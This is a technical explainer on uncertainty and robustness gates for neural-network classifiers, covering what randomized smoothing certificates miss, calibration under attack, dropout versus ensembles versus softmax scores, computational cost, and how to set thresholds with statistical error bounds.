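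## What a robustness certificate leaves out

A gate that accepts only answers with a large certified radius can still accept wrong ones. It also gives no guarantee against many changes to the input that a person would barely notice.

### Stable but wrong

A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so a confidently wrong answer can have a large radius. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer at the moment of use.

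Certified accuracy counts only answers that are both certified and correct, so it doesn't show how many certified answers are wrong. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, smoothing certified answers for 70.1% of images at radius 0.14. The certified answers were correct for 56.1% of all images and wrong for 14%. If a gate required this radius, 20% of the answers it accepted would therefore be wrong.

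*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports that smoothed classifiers often misclassify images with high confidence. It proposes fine-tuning the denoiser in front of the classifier so that the votes on such images are less decisive and the system can abstain. This may reduce the number of certified errors, but it cannot prove that none remain, so engineers still have to measure the error rate among certified answers on labelled data, as they would for any other score.

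The gate also computes the radius for the input it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. If the radius around a received frame is 0.5 and the attacker moved the original by less than that, the smoothed model would have given the original the same label. An attacker who can make larger changes may push the frame far into a region where the model gives the wrong label, and the radius there will also be large. The required radius should therefore be at least as large as the biggest change the designers expect from an attacker.

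### The smoothed model and its accuracy

The certificate does not cover the base model's answer, so a system has to act on the majority vote. Some applications cannot do this. Figueiredo and colleagues give the example of simulations of physical systems, where the output has to match the base model's.

Acting on the smoothed model's vote also means accepting that model's accuracy, which fell as the noise level σ rose in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results. Noise can even stop the smoothed model from ever predicting a class whose inputs occupy a small region. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies this effect for regions with simple shapes, such as balls.

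Suppose the base model labels frames "blocked" inside a ball of radius 90 and "clear" everywhere else. For a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, with very little variation, so virtually every noisy copy of even the frame at the ball's centre lands outside the ball. The smoothed model therefore labels that frame "clear" with the largest possible certified radius, although the base model labels it correctly. With σ = 0.2, the noise has a length of about 78 and virtually every copy stays inside. The 2020 paper also found that the largest certifiable radius in such regions falls as the number of input values grows.

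Real decision regions are not balls, and training with noise encourages a network to extend each region to include noisy copies of the training examples. Engineers can check whether smoothing has shrunk a class's region by comparing the accuracy of the base and smoothed models on each class. Average accuracy could look acceptable even if the smoothed model almost never predicted a rare but dangerous class.

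### Small changes outside the radius

The standard certificate measures changes by Euclidean length, so small changes to many input values can add up to a large one. Brightening all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the image by √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. This change is practically invisible, but it is well outside a certified radius of 0.5. That radius covers an equal change to every value only if the change is less than a third of a step.

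Other harmless changes move an image even further. If shifting the camera slightly changes a tenth of the values by 0.1 each, the distance is 12.3. The certificate then gives no information about whether the answer will change. The answer may well stay the same, particularly if the network was trained with noise, but engineers have to test this.

Many attack studies instead limit the largest change to any single input value (the maximum norm). The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the certified radius in the maximum norm as the Euclidean radius divided by √d, where *d* is the number of input values. Covering changes of 2/255 per value on ImageNet therefore requires a Euclidean radius of 3.04. Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 was only 12%.

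Different noise does not remove this limit. The maximum norm belongs to a family called p-norms, which raise each change to the power *p*, add up the results and take the *p*-th root. Euclidean length has p = 2, and larger values of *p* give more weight to the largest changes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each input value. For a broad class of such distributions and p above 2, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to

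1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

or faster. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one, so at the same noise level the limit falls by a factor of 7 for the maximum norm and 2.6 for p = 4.

A similar result holds for Euclidean length. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues (2021), which is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. With Gaussian noise, that radius grows roughly as σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d and leaves a limit of about 5σ regardless of image size. The bound is therefore a serious obstacle only if the network cannot tolerate more total noise in larger images, and Cohen and colleagues expect that it can.

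Adding noise only to the inputs an attacker controls reduces *d*. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, did this for language models that classify network traffic. Depending on the dataset, an attacker can directly set 14 to 27 features, such as packet sizes and port numbers. A change of 0.05 to each of 14 features has a Euclidean length of only 0.19. On two of the three datasets, the smoothed models correctly classified and certified 55% to 100% of samples at the distance needed to cover such changes.

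Most of the improvement over ordinary smoothing came from training and certifying with the same kind of noise. When Li also trained the comparison model with noise on every feature, the advantage on one dataset fell from up to 72 percentage points to between 4 and 19. The certificate also assumes all other features stay fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who influences them indirectly, for example by changing the timing of a whole exchange.

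### Errors over many queries

A certificate is invalid if its estimated vote share, and therefore its radius, is too high. Each certificate has a probability of at most α of being invalid. At the usual α of 0.001, a system that handles a million queries a day could issue up to 1,000 invalid certificates a day on average. The actual number may be much lower. With 10,000 copies, for example, the estimate cannot exceed 0.99931, so an input whose true vote share is higher than that cannot get an invalid certificate. An invalid certificate does harm only if someone changes the input within the reported radius and the change alters the answer.

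The objection to probabilistic certificates in *LipNeXt* is weaker if a smaller α reduces the certified radius only slightly. The next table shows the reduction for σ = 0.5 when the model gives every noisy copy the same label.

| α | Invalid certificates per million queries, at most on average | Radius with 10,000 copies | Copies needed for radius 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000 | 1.60 | 10,000 |
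| One in a million | 1 | 1.50 | 20,000 |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | 1.43 | 30,000 |

At a million queries a day, an α of one in a billion allows an average of one invalid certificate about every 2.7 years. If some noisy copies disagree, keeping the same margin for sampling error takes about 2.4 times as many copies at an α of one in a million as at one in a thousand, and about 3.8 times as many at one in a billion. Engineers can therefore choose α based on the expected number of queries, with a moderate increase in computation.

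Repeated queries are a reason to choose a small α. If an attacker submits the same input 1,000 times and the system draws fresh noise each time, the chance of at least one invalid certificate can reach 63% at α = 0.001. At α = 0.000001, that chance is at most 0.1%.

No choice of α reduces the risk to zero, so the objection stands for any use that needs certainty. But requiring certainty can lower certified accuracy. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the largest *LipNeXt* network had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, whereas Sun and colleagues' smoothed system with a fixed σ of 0.5 reached 52.4%. Both kinds of certificate also depend on correct software and sufficiently accurate arithmetic. Smoothing also depends on the quality of its random numbers, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) considers attacks on the generator that produces them. When α is one in a billion,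 faults like these may be more likely than a false certificate caused by an unlucky sample.

### The radius as an uncertainty score

If σ, α and the number of copies are fixed, the radius depends only on the number of votes for the leading class. The radius and the vote share therefore rank inputs in the same order, and a gate gains nothing by using both.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) compared the certified radius with softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and found very little correlation. Some CIFAR-10 images had high confidence and a small radius, while many ImageNet images had low confidence and a large radius. One reason is that a noisy copy classified with 51% confidence counts as much as one classified with 99%. Many ImageNet images also had the maximum radius of about 0.95, so the radius could not rank them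 against each other. The two scores measure different things, and a gate may benefit from combining them. Because the comparison did not involve correctness, it does not show which score is better at finding errors.

A high vote share does not show that an input is familiar. Hein and colleagues' proof about ReLU networks suggests that very far from the training data, the gap between the class scores can become so large that noise no longer changes the answer. All noisy copies then agree, and the input gets the maximum radius. This could affect sensors with a wide range of values, though the proof does not apply directly to images. A low vote share is more informative, because it shows that the answer depends on small details of the input.

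Noisy copies of an input can agree on a wrong label, so the vote share is not a calibrated probability that the label is correct. To calibrate it, engineers can group predictions on held-out data by vote share and measure the accuracy of each group. The measured accuracies apply only to similar data and, without further guarantees, only when nobody is attacking the system.

### Certifying the confidence

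An attacker can worsen a network's calibration without changing its predicted labels. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tested such attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255. The network's calibration error rose from 3.7% to 47.2% while its accuracy stayed the same, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. Training the network on adversarial examples helped, but its calibration error was already 9.0% without an attack and could still rise to 13.5%.

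Kumar and colleagues protect the confidence of individual answers. Instead of counting votes, they average the softmax confidence over the noisy copies and compute how far an attacker could lower this average. The simplest bound applies the half-space argument to the average *e*. After a change of length *r*, the average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − r/σ)

The basic bound is very cautious because it allows for a network whose confidence is 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other. The improved bound uses the distribution of confidence values. It takes the share of noisy copies of the input at or above each of several confidence levels, applies the half-space argument to each share, and adds up the results.

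Suppose every noisy copy of the input has a confidence of at least 0.6 and half of them reach 0.9, so the average is at least 0.75. After a change of length 0.5σ, the simple lower bound on the average is 0.57. In the improved bound, the attacker can lower only the share of copies that reach 0.9, from 50% to 31%, so the average is at least 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.31, or 0.69. Sampling error lowers this bound slightly, because with 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, each share is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points.

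A gate with a confidence threshold of 0.65 could accept the answer based on this result, because no attack of that size would push the confidence below the threshold. But Kumar and colleagues stress that their method does not guarantee calibration. If the network is wrong on half of the answers to which it gives 0.75 confidence, the certificate can still hold even though 0.75 overstates how often those answers are right.

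Emde and colleagues estimate the worst calibration an attacker could cause across a whole dataset. They consider only answers whose labels are certified by randomized smoothing, so the attacker can change each answer's confidence within known bounds but not its label. The squared error is largest when the attacker lowers the confidence of every correct answer to its lower bound and raises that of every wrong answer to its upper bound. This gives an exact formula for the worst Brier score the bounds allow. The worst calibration error is harder to find because a change in confidence can also move an answer into another bin, so they search for it numerically.

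The next table shows this estimate for CIFAR-10. The networks in the middle column trained on attacks that target accuracy, and those in the last column also trained on attacks that target calibration.

| Radius | Worst calibration error found, accuracy training | Worst calibration error found, calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 49.3% | 41.3% |
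| 1.00 | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The last column gives the better of two versions of the training at each radius. On ImageNet, the extra training made a difference of only 1% to 2%. The numerical search may miss the true worst case, but real attacks could do less damage because an attacker may be unable to push every answer to its bound at once. Even so, errors above 40% at a radius of 0.5 are far too large for a gate to treat the confidence as a reliable probability under attack.

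### Filtering the votes

A certificate can become invalid if engineers try to improve the vote by discarding noisy copies on which the base model is unsure. Suppose a system runs the base model on 1,000 noisy copies of an input and keeps the 400 it classifies with high confidence, 396 as class A and 4 as class B. Class A then has 99% of the remaining votes, and putting 0.99 into the usual formula gives a radius of 2.33σ.

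The half-space argument, however, limits how much the probability of a fixed event can change when the input moves. "The system keeps the copy and the base model labels it A" is such an event, with an estimated probability of 0.396. The share of A among the kept copies is a ratio, and moving the input also changes how many copies the system keeps. The correct calculation uses the joint probabilities, 0.396 for A and 0.004 for B:

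(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.396) − Φ⁻¹(0.004)) ≈ 1.19σ

This is about half the invalid radius. Allowing for sampling error at α = 0.001 reduces it to about 0.88σ.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example in which the answer changes within the invalid radius. The input is a single number, and σ is 1. The base model is confident only below −1, where it answers 0, and above 1, where it answers 1. For an input of −0.1, the system keeps 32% of the noisy copies, and the model answers 0 on 57.6% of those. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at zero, which is 0.1 away. Computing the radius from the joint probabilities gives exactly 0.1.

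In September 2026, Khilji and colleagues reported the same error in the released image code of AuditVotes, a published smoothing method. The code keeps only the noisy copies with softmax confidence above 0.9 and calculates the radius from their votes. Khilji and colleagues ran the code with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes. The table shows the share of images reported as correct and certified at a radius of 0.5.

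| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered votes, released formula | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Filtered votes, joint probabilities | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

Khilji and colleagues then searched for actual failures among 128 images, chosen without looking at the model's output. They confirmed a change of label inside the reported radius for 12 of the images. The reported certificates can therefore be false in practice, though this result does not establish how common such failures are across the dataset. The correction needs no extra forward passes, because the system only has to include the rejected copies in the total. Once corrected, the filter certified fewer images than ordinary smoothing, so it had no benefit in this test.

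The released formula, which uses the share among kept copies, gives a valid radius if the region of kept inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two kept points stays inside it. A confidence filter usually does not meet this condition, because it keeps separate regions for different classes, with a gap of uncertain inputs between them. Khilji and colleagues also proved that, for an arbitrary filter, the share among kept copies cannot guarantee any radius above zero.

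A system can still take the base model's uncertainty into account by counting "uncertain" as a separate outcome, as Däubener and colleagues do. Suppose the model classifies 80 of 100 noisy copies of an input as A and 20 as B, which gives a radius of 0.84σ before allowing for sampling error. If the system counts 5 of the A predictions and 15 of the B predictions as uncertain because of their uncertainty scores, the shares become 0.75 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.20 for "uncertain". The radius within which B cannot overtake A rises to 1.16σ, although a smaller perturbation may make the system return "uncertain" and reject the input. On CIFAR-10, Däubener and colleagues obtained radii up to 20.9% larger with this method, which also helped to detect unfamiliar images.

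## Deciding whether repeated sampling is worth its cost

Extra forward passes are worth running only if they help the gate stop errors that it would miss using a single softmax output. In a May 2026 study of robot safety gates, neither dropout nor a small ensemble improved on softmax scores enough to matter.

### A robot gate that hardly needed extra passes

Gaus and colleagues trained networks to recognize human activities on three datasets. Accuracy was 96.5% on iAssist (8 activities), 63.5% on EGO4D (7 activities) and about 46% on GTEA (20 activities). They compared seven scores: four from a single softmax output, two from 30 dropout passes and one from an ensemble of three networks. The table shows five of these scores on EGO4D. Because each answer is either right or wrong, a perfect ranking would have a rank correlation of only 0.83 at EGO4D's error rate.

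| Score | Passes | Rank correlation with errors | AUROC | Same decision as softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 1 | 0.288 | 0.666 | – |
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 0.287 | 0.666 | 97.9% |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 30 | 0.264 | 0.647 | 98.1% |
| Dropout, variance | 30 | 0.283 | 0.660 | 99.2% |
| Ensemble of three, entropy | 3 | 0.300 | 0.673 | 99.5% |

For the last column, Gaus and colleagues set the thresholds so that all gates had the same acceptance rate. The dropout-entropy and softmax-entropy gates always agreed on at least 97.8% of the 1,875 test samples, so they differed on at most 41. Because their acceptance rates were equal, each gate accepted at most about 20 samples that the other rejected, so their false accepts can differ by at most about 20. The network makes about 680 errors in total.

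The threshold mattered far more than the choice of score. In a simulation by Gaus and colleagues, a robot went left, straight or right according to the predicted activity, or waited if the gate rejected the prediction. Loosening the threshold raised the collision rate from 7% to 35% and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When they set every gate to act 40% of the time, three softmax scores and dropout entropy led to nearly the same number of collisions. The simulation did not include the ensemble.

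The fallback also had a large effect. Driving straight on instead of waiting raised both costs and collisions, but barely changed how the scores compared. The simulation is crude because it uses an arbitrary rule to turn activities into movements, but it suggests that engineers should get the threshold and the fallback right before adding extra passes.

These results apply only to networks that are accurate enough. Gaus and colleagues trained the same design on between 5% and 70% of the data and called a network competent when its scores ranked errors better than chance in all three training runs, with little variation between runs. Networks met this criterion at about 33% accuracy on GTEA, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on iAssist, so the minimum accuracy differs by dataset. The criterion is lenient. The full GTEA network met it, but when the researchers removed half the video frames, 56% of the answers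 the gate accepted were wrong, the same share as without a gate.

When Gaus and colleagues left a random fifth of the activities out of training, softmax entropy, a single-pass score, detected them with an AUROC of only 0.35 on EGO4D. The network was usually more confident about the unknown activities than about the known ones. This result covers only softmax entropy, so it does not show whether dropout would have done better.

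### Where earlier studies found a larger difference

Weiss and Tonella found in 2021 that dropout did no better than softmax scores in a gate. They extended the work in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022). Both studies used ordinary and corrupted images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and datasets of handwritten digits and traffic signs. They ranked the scores by the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the accuracy of accepted answers.

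The 2022 study ranked 15 scores on the three datasets for which it trained its own networks. The average rank was 6.2 for softmax confidence, 6.1 to 7.3 for the dropout scores, and 2.8 to 7.6 for the scores from ensembles of 50 networks. Scores from networks with probability distributions in place of fixed weights came last, with average ranks of 12 or worse.

The ensemble achieves its best rank, 2.8, with the variation ratio, but this rank is partly an artefact. The variation ratio can take so few values that it often cannot hit the intended threshold, and here it accepted too many images. At the strictest setting on corrupted digits, it accepted 65% of images, and 91% of the accepted labels were right. The ensemble's predictive entropy accepted 45%, and 96% were right. The variation ratio ranks higher because the harmonic mean weights acceptance and accuracy equally, but it let through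 about three times as many errors. Predictive entropy would therefore usually be the better score for a safety gate, despite its lower rank.

The comparison is cleaner on CIFAR-10, because three of the gates each accepted 83% of images. The error rate among accepted images was 11% with softmax confidence, 11% with dropout and 6% with the ensemble, where the last two gates used the average softmax value. The ensemble also made fewer errors before gating (14% instead of 18%), which explains part of its lead. It also ranked its errors better, as about 36% of them passed the gate, compared with about half of the single network's.

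Dropout did much worse than ensembles at predicting failures in a driving simulator. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared the two in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, using networks that steer a car from camera images. The simulated drives came from earlier work and included 265 failures, such as leaving the road, caused by bad weather, darkness or deliberately flawed networks. Each method had to raise an alarm one to three seconds before a failure. The table gives averages over the three sets of failures. F3 combines the two percentages but gives much more weight to catching failures.

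| Method | Failures caught | Alarms that were right | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 76 |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 88% | 36% | 74 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 94 |

Dropout caught almost as many failures as the ensembles, but most of its alarms were false. Running more passes did not help. Grewal and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the same failures they report, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. A steering network outputs a number, not class probabilities, so they had no softmax score to compare against.

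The three groups therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Where researchers compared dropout with softmax scores, dropout offered little or no advantage. The groups differ mainly about ensembles, which may be due to their study designs. Gaus and colleagues used only three networks and compared decisions on ordinary test data. The other studies used up to 50 networks and included corrupted images or bad weather, where separately trained networks are more likely to disagree.

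There are exceptions in both directions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), dropout with learned rates had better interval coverage than an ensemble of ten. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) used dropout entropy to decide which brain scans to refer to a doctor. Accuracy was about 98% when the gate accepted 95% of scans, while a separate single-pass output trained to predict confidence failed completely. This failure is a reason to be cautious about trained confidence outputs, but it doesn't show that dropout beats ordinary softmax confidence.

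### Why better calibration may change nothing

A gate with a threshold uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a network labels 1,000 frames, and two scores sort them into the same three groups:

| Frames | Correct | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 (98%) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 270 (90%) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 140 (70%) | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Score B is perfectly calibrated, while score A has an expected calibration error of 0.066. To accept 80% of frames, the gate can use a threshold of 0.95 on score A or 0.80 on score B. It accepts the same 800 frames with either score, 40 of them wrong, so score B's better calibration does not reduce false accepts.

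Calibration does matter if the engineer treats the threshold as a probability. A gate that accepts frames whose labels are scored as at least 95% likely to be correct would admit the middle group under score A, although only 90% of those labels are correct. Under score B, it would accept only the first 500 frames. Recalibrating a score without moving the threshold can therefore change a gate's behaviour considerably, but moving the threshold on the original score could have the same effect.

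In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) proved that recalibrating scores without changing their order leaves the accepted set unchanged at any given acceptance rate. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are three or more classes. For example, an input with raw outputs of 1, 0 and −10 has a softmax confidence of 0.73, and one with outputs of 1.8, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.75. At a temperature of 2, these confidences become 0.62 and 0.55, so the order reverses. The second input's confidence falls more because two other classes gain probability instead of one.

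Such reversals rarely help much. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling clearly improved the calibration of three networks but hardly changed how well their gates worked. Ensembles of five networks helped most, because averaging separate networks changes the order of the outputs.

Rabanser and Papernot also list reasons besides poor ranking that a gate falls short of a perfect one. The labels may be inherently uncertain, the network may be too weak, the test set may be too small, training may have stopped short of the best fit, or the data may have shifted. A new score can correct only the ranking. If most errors come from a weak network, the computation for 20 passes would be better used to run a larger network.

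### Matching the score to the failure

Different scores detect different problems, but averaging over a test set obscures these differences. The next table shows how the two repeated-sampling scores should behave.

| Failure | Dropout score | Vote share from smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input, such as a first snowfall | Should rise, because the training data do not settle the answer and the variants can disagree | Falls only if the input happens to lie near a decision boundary |
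| Ambiguous input, such as a digit between 1 and 4 | Predictive entropy should rise; mutual information should stay low, because the variants agree that both answers are plausible | Should usually fall, because such inputs tend to lie near a boundary |
| Small hostile change | May not rise, because an attacker can look for a change that fools all the variants | May stay high, but the answer cannot change if the original input's certified radius covers the change |
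| Sensor noise | Should rise if the noise hides the object or was rare in training | Should fall if a little more noise tips copies across a boundary |
| Systematic training error | Stays low, because all the variants learned the same mistake | Stays high, because nearby inputs get the same wrong answer |

For most of these failures, a single-pass score is a serious alternative to repeated sampling. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, tested 16 scores on small images of digits and clothing. The table shows how well five of them separated four kinds of problem image from ordinary clothing images, measured by AUROC. The distance score, which needs only one pass, compares the network's internal activations with those of training images in the predicted class.

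| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Digits instead of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble of 20, predictive entropy | 0.89 | – | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Distance from training activations | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Mutual information was better on unfamiliar images and worse on ambiguous ones, as the theory suggests. But softmax entropy detected ambiguity as well as dropout did, and the distance score was better than dropout at detecting everything else. Together, softmax entropy and the distance score detect more kinds of failure than dropout does, and they need only one forward pass. The distance score could not detect ambiguity in this test because Weiss and colleagues put ambiguous images in the training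 data, which made them familiar. It did well on adversarial images, but it may do worse against attacks that target it, since these attacks targeted only the network's label.

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) compared similar methods on larger networks. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which measures how common an input's internal features were in training, needs one pass through the network. It detected unfamiliar images better than five dropout passes on three of four datasets, though on two of those three the margin was under 3 AUROC points. An ensemble of five networks also beat dropout on three of the four. Test-time augmentation averages predictions over altered copies of the input, much as smoothing does. It was almost 10 points better than dropout on CIFAR-10 but worse on two other datasets.

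None of these comparisons includes randomized smoothing, so the expectations for its vote share are based on how the method works. The main reason to accept the extra computation of smoothing is its certificate against small adversarial changes to the input. Among the alternatives, only Lipschitz-bounded networks offer a comparable guarantee, and they provide it in one forward pass.

No score in either table reliably catches a systematic training error. *SECURE-AI* (2026) gives the example of a network that detects coughs in sound recordings. With 20 dropout passes, the average entropy was 0.451 for wrong answers and 0.571 for right ones, so the network was more certain when it was wrong. Accepting only the most confident half of the answers lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points. This result contradicts Weiss and Tonella's advice that a gate based on uncertainty is always effective.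 Only labelled test data can reveal such a problem.

### Counting the cost

The next table compares three typical settings, assuming that each pass takes 5 milliseconds, passes run one after another, and the vehicle moves at 10 metres per second. The network has 11.17 million four-byte weights, the size of the image classifier in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026).

| | 20 dropout passes | Five-network ensemble | 1,000 smoothing copies |
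|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 20 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Delay | 0.1 s | 0.025 s | 5 s |
| Distance travelled meanwhile | 1 m | 0.25 m | 50 m |
| Memory for weights | 45 MB | 223 MB | 45 MB |
| Networks to train | 1 | 5 | 1 for each noise level |

Smoothing also needs a first batch of about 100 passes to choose the candidate class. Dropout needs one more pass if the system takes its answer from the unmodified network. The ensemble takes the least computation to run but the most to train. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, training took 15 minutes for one network, 18 minutes with dropout and 75 minutes for an ensemble of four.

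Batching can reduce much of the delay. A graphics processor may handle 20 copies of a small image in little more time than one, because a single copy leaves most of the processor's arithmetic units idle. Once the copies fill the processor, the time grows in proportion to their number. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds for a test run with one pass per image and 21.0 seconds with ten, or about 2 seconds for each extra pass.

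Grewal and colleagues ran passes in parallel on a 16-thread processor. Per image, an ensemble of 5 networks took 2.5 milliseconds and one of 50 took 17.7, while dropout took 13.6 milliseconds for 32 passes and 46.9 for 128. Both methods took 0.35 to 0.5 milliseconds per pass, so the small ensemble was faster only because it needed fewer passes. At the same rate, 1,000 noisy copies for randomized smoothing would take at least 0.35 seconds, longer than ten frames of 30-frame-per-second video, even for this small network.

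Batching also takes memory. A thousand copies of a 224 × 224 colour image take up about 600 MB before the network computes anything, and its intermediate results can take up far more. Splitting the copies into batches of 100 cuts the memory tenfold but brings back some of the delay. Batching doesn't reduce the total arithmetic, so it saves little energy on a battery-powered robot. It also doesn't shorten the delay if other cameras or programs already keep the processor busy.

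Running fewer passes is often the easiest way to reduce computation. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 dropout passes gave nearly the same accuracy among accepted answers as 100. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Smoothing is harder to cut back because the number of copies limits the radius it can certify.

### What the extra passes buy

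An engineer can decide by running the softmax gate and the dropout gate on the same labelled outputs at the same acceptance rate. Only the outputs on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose each gate accepts 9,000 of 10,000 outputs, including 150 that the other rejects. If 60 of the softmax gate's 150 are wrong and 40 of the dropout gate's are, switching to dropout reduces false accepts by 20. The standard error of that difference is about √(60 + 40), or 10, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller than 20.

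With 20 passes per output instead of one, preventing those 20 errors takes 190,000 extra passes, or 9,500 per error. A stricter softmax threshold might prevent as many errors without extra passes. If a fifth of the outputs just inside the threshold are wrong, rejecting another 100 outputs would remove 20 errors and 80 correct answers. The extra passes would then avoid about 100 uses of the fallback per 10,000 outputs. The stricter threshold is better if the fallback is a brief pause, but the extra passes may be worthwhile if each rejection stops a vehicle in traffic or calls a doctor.

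The engineer should repeat the comparison on shifted data and include a small ensemble and a single-pass distance score, since either may prevent more errors than dropout while using fewer forward passes.

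## Setting the threshold and stating an error rate

A gate's designers must choose a threshold and then state how often the outputs the gate accepts are wrong. Both steps need labelled data that was not used to train the network. A threshold chosen for its low error rate on one dataset will usually have a higher error rate on another, so the stated rate must account for how the threshold was chosen.

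### Reading the curve

Engineers can sort labelled outputs from least to most uncertain and record, for each threshold, the acceptance rate and the error rate among accepted outputs. *SelectiveNet* (2019) reports both rates at four thresholds for Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes on CIFAR-10. The table converts these rates to counts per 10,000 images. Its last column compares each row with the one above and shows how many additional correct answers the gate rejects for each additional error it stops.

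| Acceptance rate | Error among accepted | False accepts | False rejects | Added false rejects per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 679 | 0 | – |
| 95% | 4.58% | 435 | 256 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.92% | 263 | 584 | 1.9 |
| 85% | 1.82% | 155 | 976 | 3.6 |

If a false accept is three times as bad as a false reject, lowering the acceptance rate from 95% to 90% is worthwhile, but lowering it to 85% is not. If it is ten times as bad, the gate should accept 85% or less. Softmax confidence from a single pass gave almost the same curve, with an error rate of 1.78% at 85% acceptance.

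Chow's reject rule of 1970 applies the same reasoning to a single output. If a false accept is *k* times as bad as a false reject, the gate should accept an output only when its probability of being wrong is below 1/(k + 1), or 1% for k = 99. Unlike the curve, which requires only a ranking, the rule requires calibrated probabilities.

Some costs are hard to state, such as the cost of disengaging an autopilot, an example Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They instead fix a tolerable error rate and accept as many outputs as it allows, an approach known as selective classification.

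### A binomial bound on accepted errors

Suppose engineers fix a threshold and run the gate on fresh labelled data, called the calibration set. It accepts 800 outputs, of which 8 are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but a gate with a true rate of 1.5% would do this well about 15% of the time. A defensible claim uses the upper bound *b*, the error rate at which 8 or fewer errors would occur with a small probability δ:

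Σⱼ₌₀⁸ C(800, j) bʲ (1 − b)⁸⁰⁰⁻ʲ = δ

C(800, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* outputs from 800. With δ = 0.05, *b* is about 1.8%. *b* is the Clopper-Pearson bound again, now used as an upper limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compares it with the simpler Hoeffding bound, which would give 5.3% here.

The error bound holds with 95% confidence, which means that if the engineers repeated the procedure with many new calibration sets, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true error rate among accepted outputs.

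The 1.8% bound holds only if the engineers chose the threshold without looking at these labels. If they used these labels to pick it from ten candidates, the one they picked may have done well by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates, which raises the bound to about 2.3%. They could instead choose the threshold on half the data and test it on the other half, but if the test half had 400 accepted outputs with 4 errors, the bound would also be about 2.3%.

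The full procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the target error rate, δ and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. Compute the score for every calibration case exactly as in operation, with the same number of passes.
3. For each candidate, count the accepted outputs and the errors among them.
4. Compute the upper bound for each candidate, using δ divided by the number of candidates.
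5. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. If there is none, report that these data cannot support the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to reduce the number of candidate thresholds, testing only 13 on 5,000 images. With a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, their gate accepted 78.6% of CIFAR-10 test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. Their proof treats each threshold as fixed, but the search picks it based on earlier results, so a list of thresholds fixed in advance is safer.

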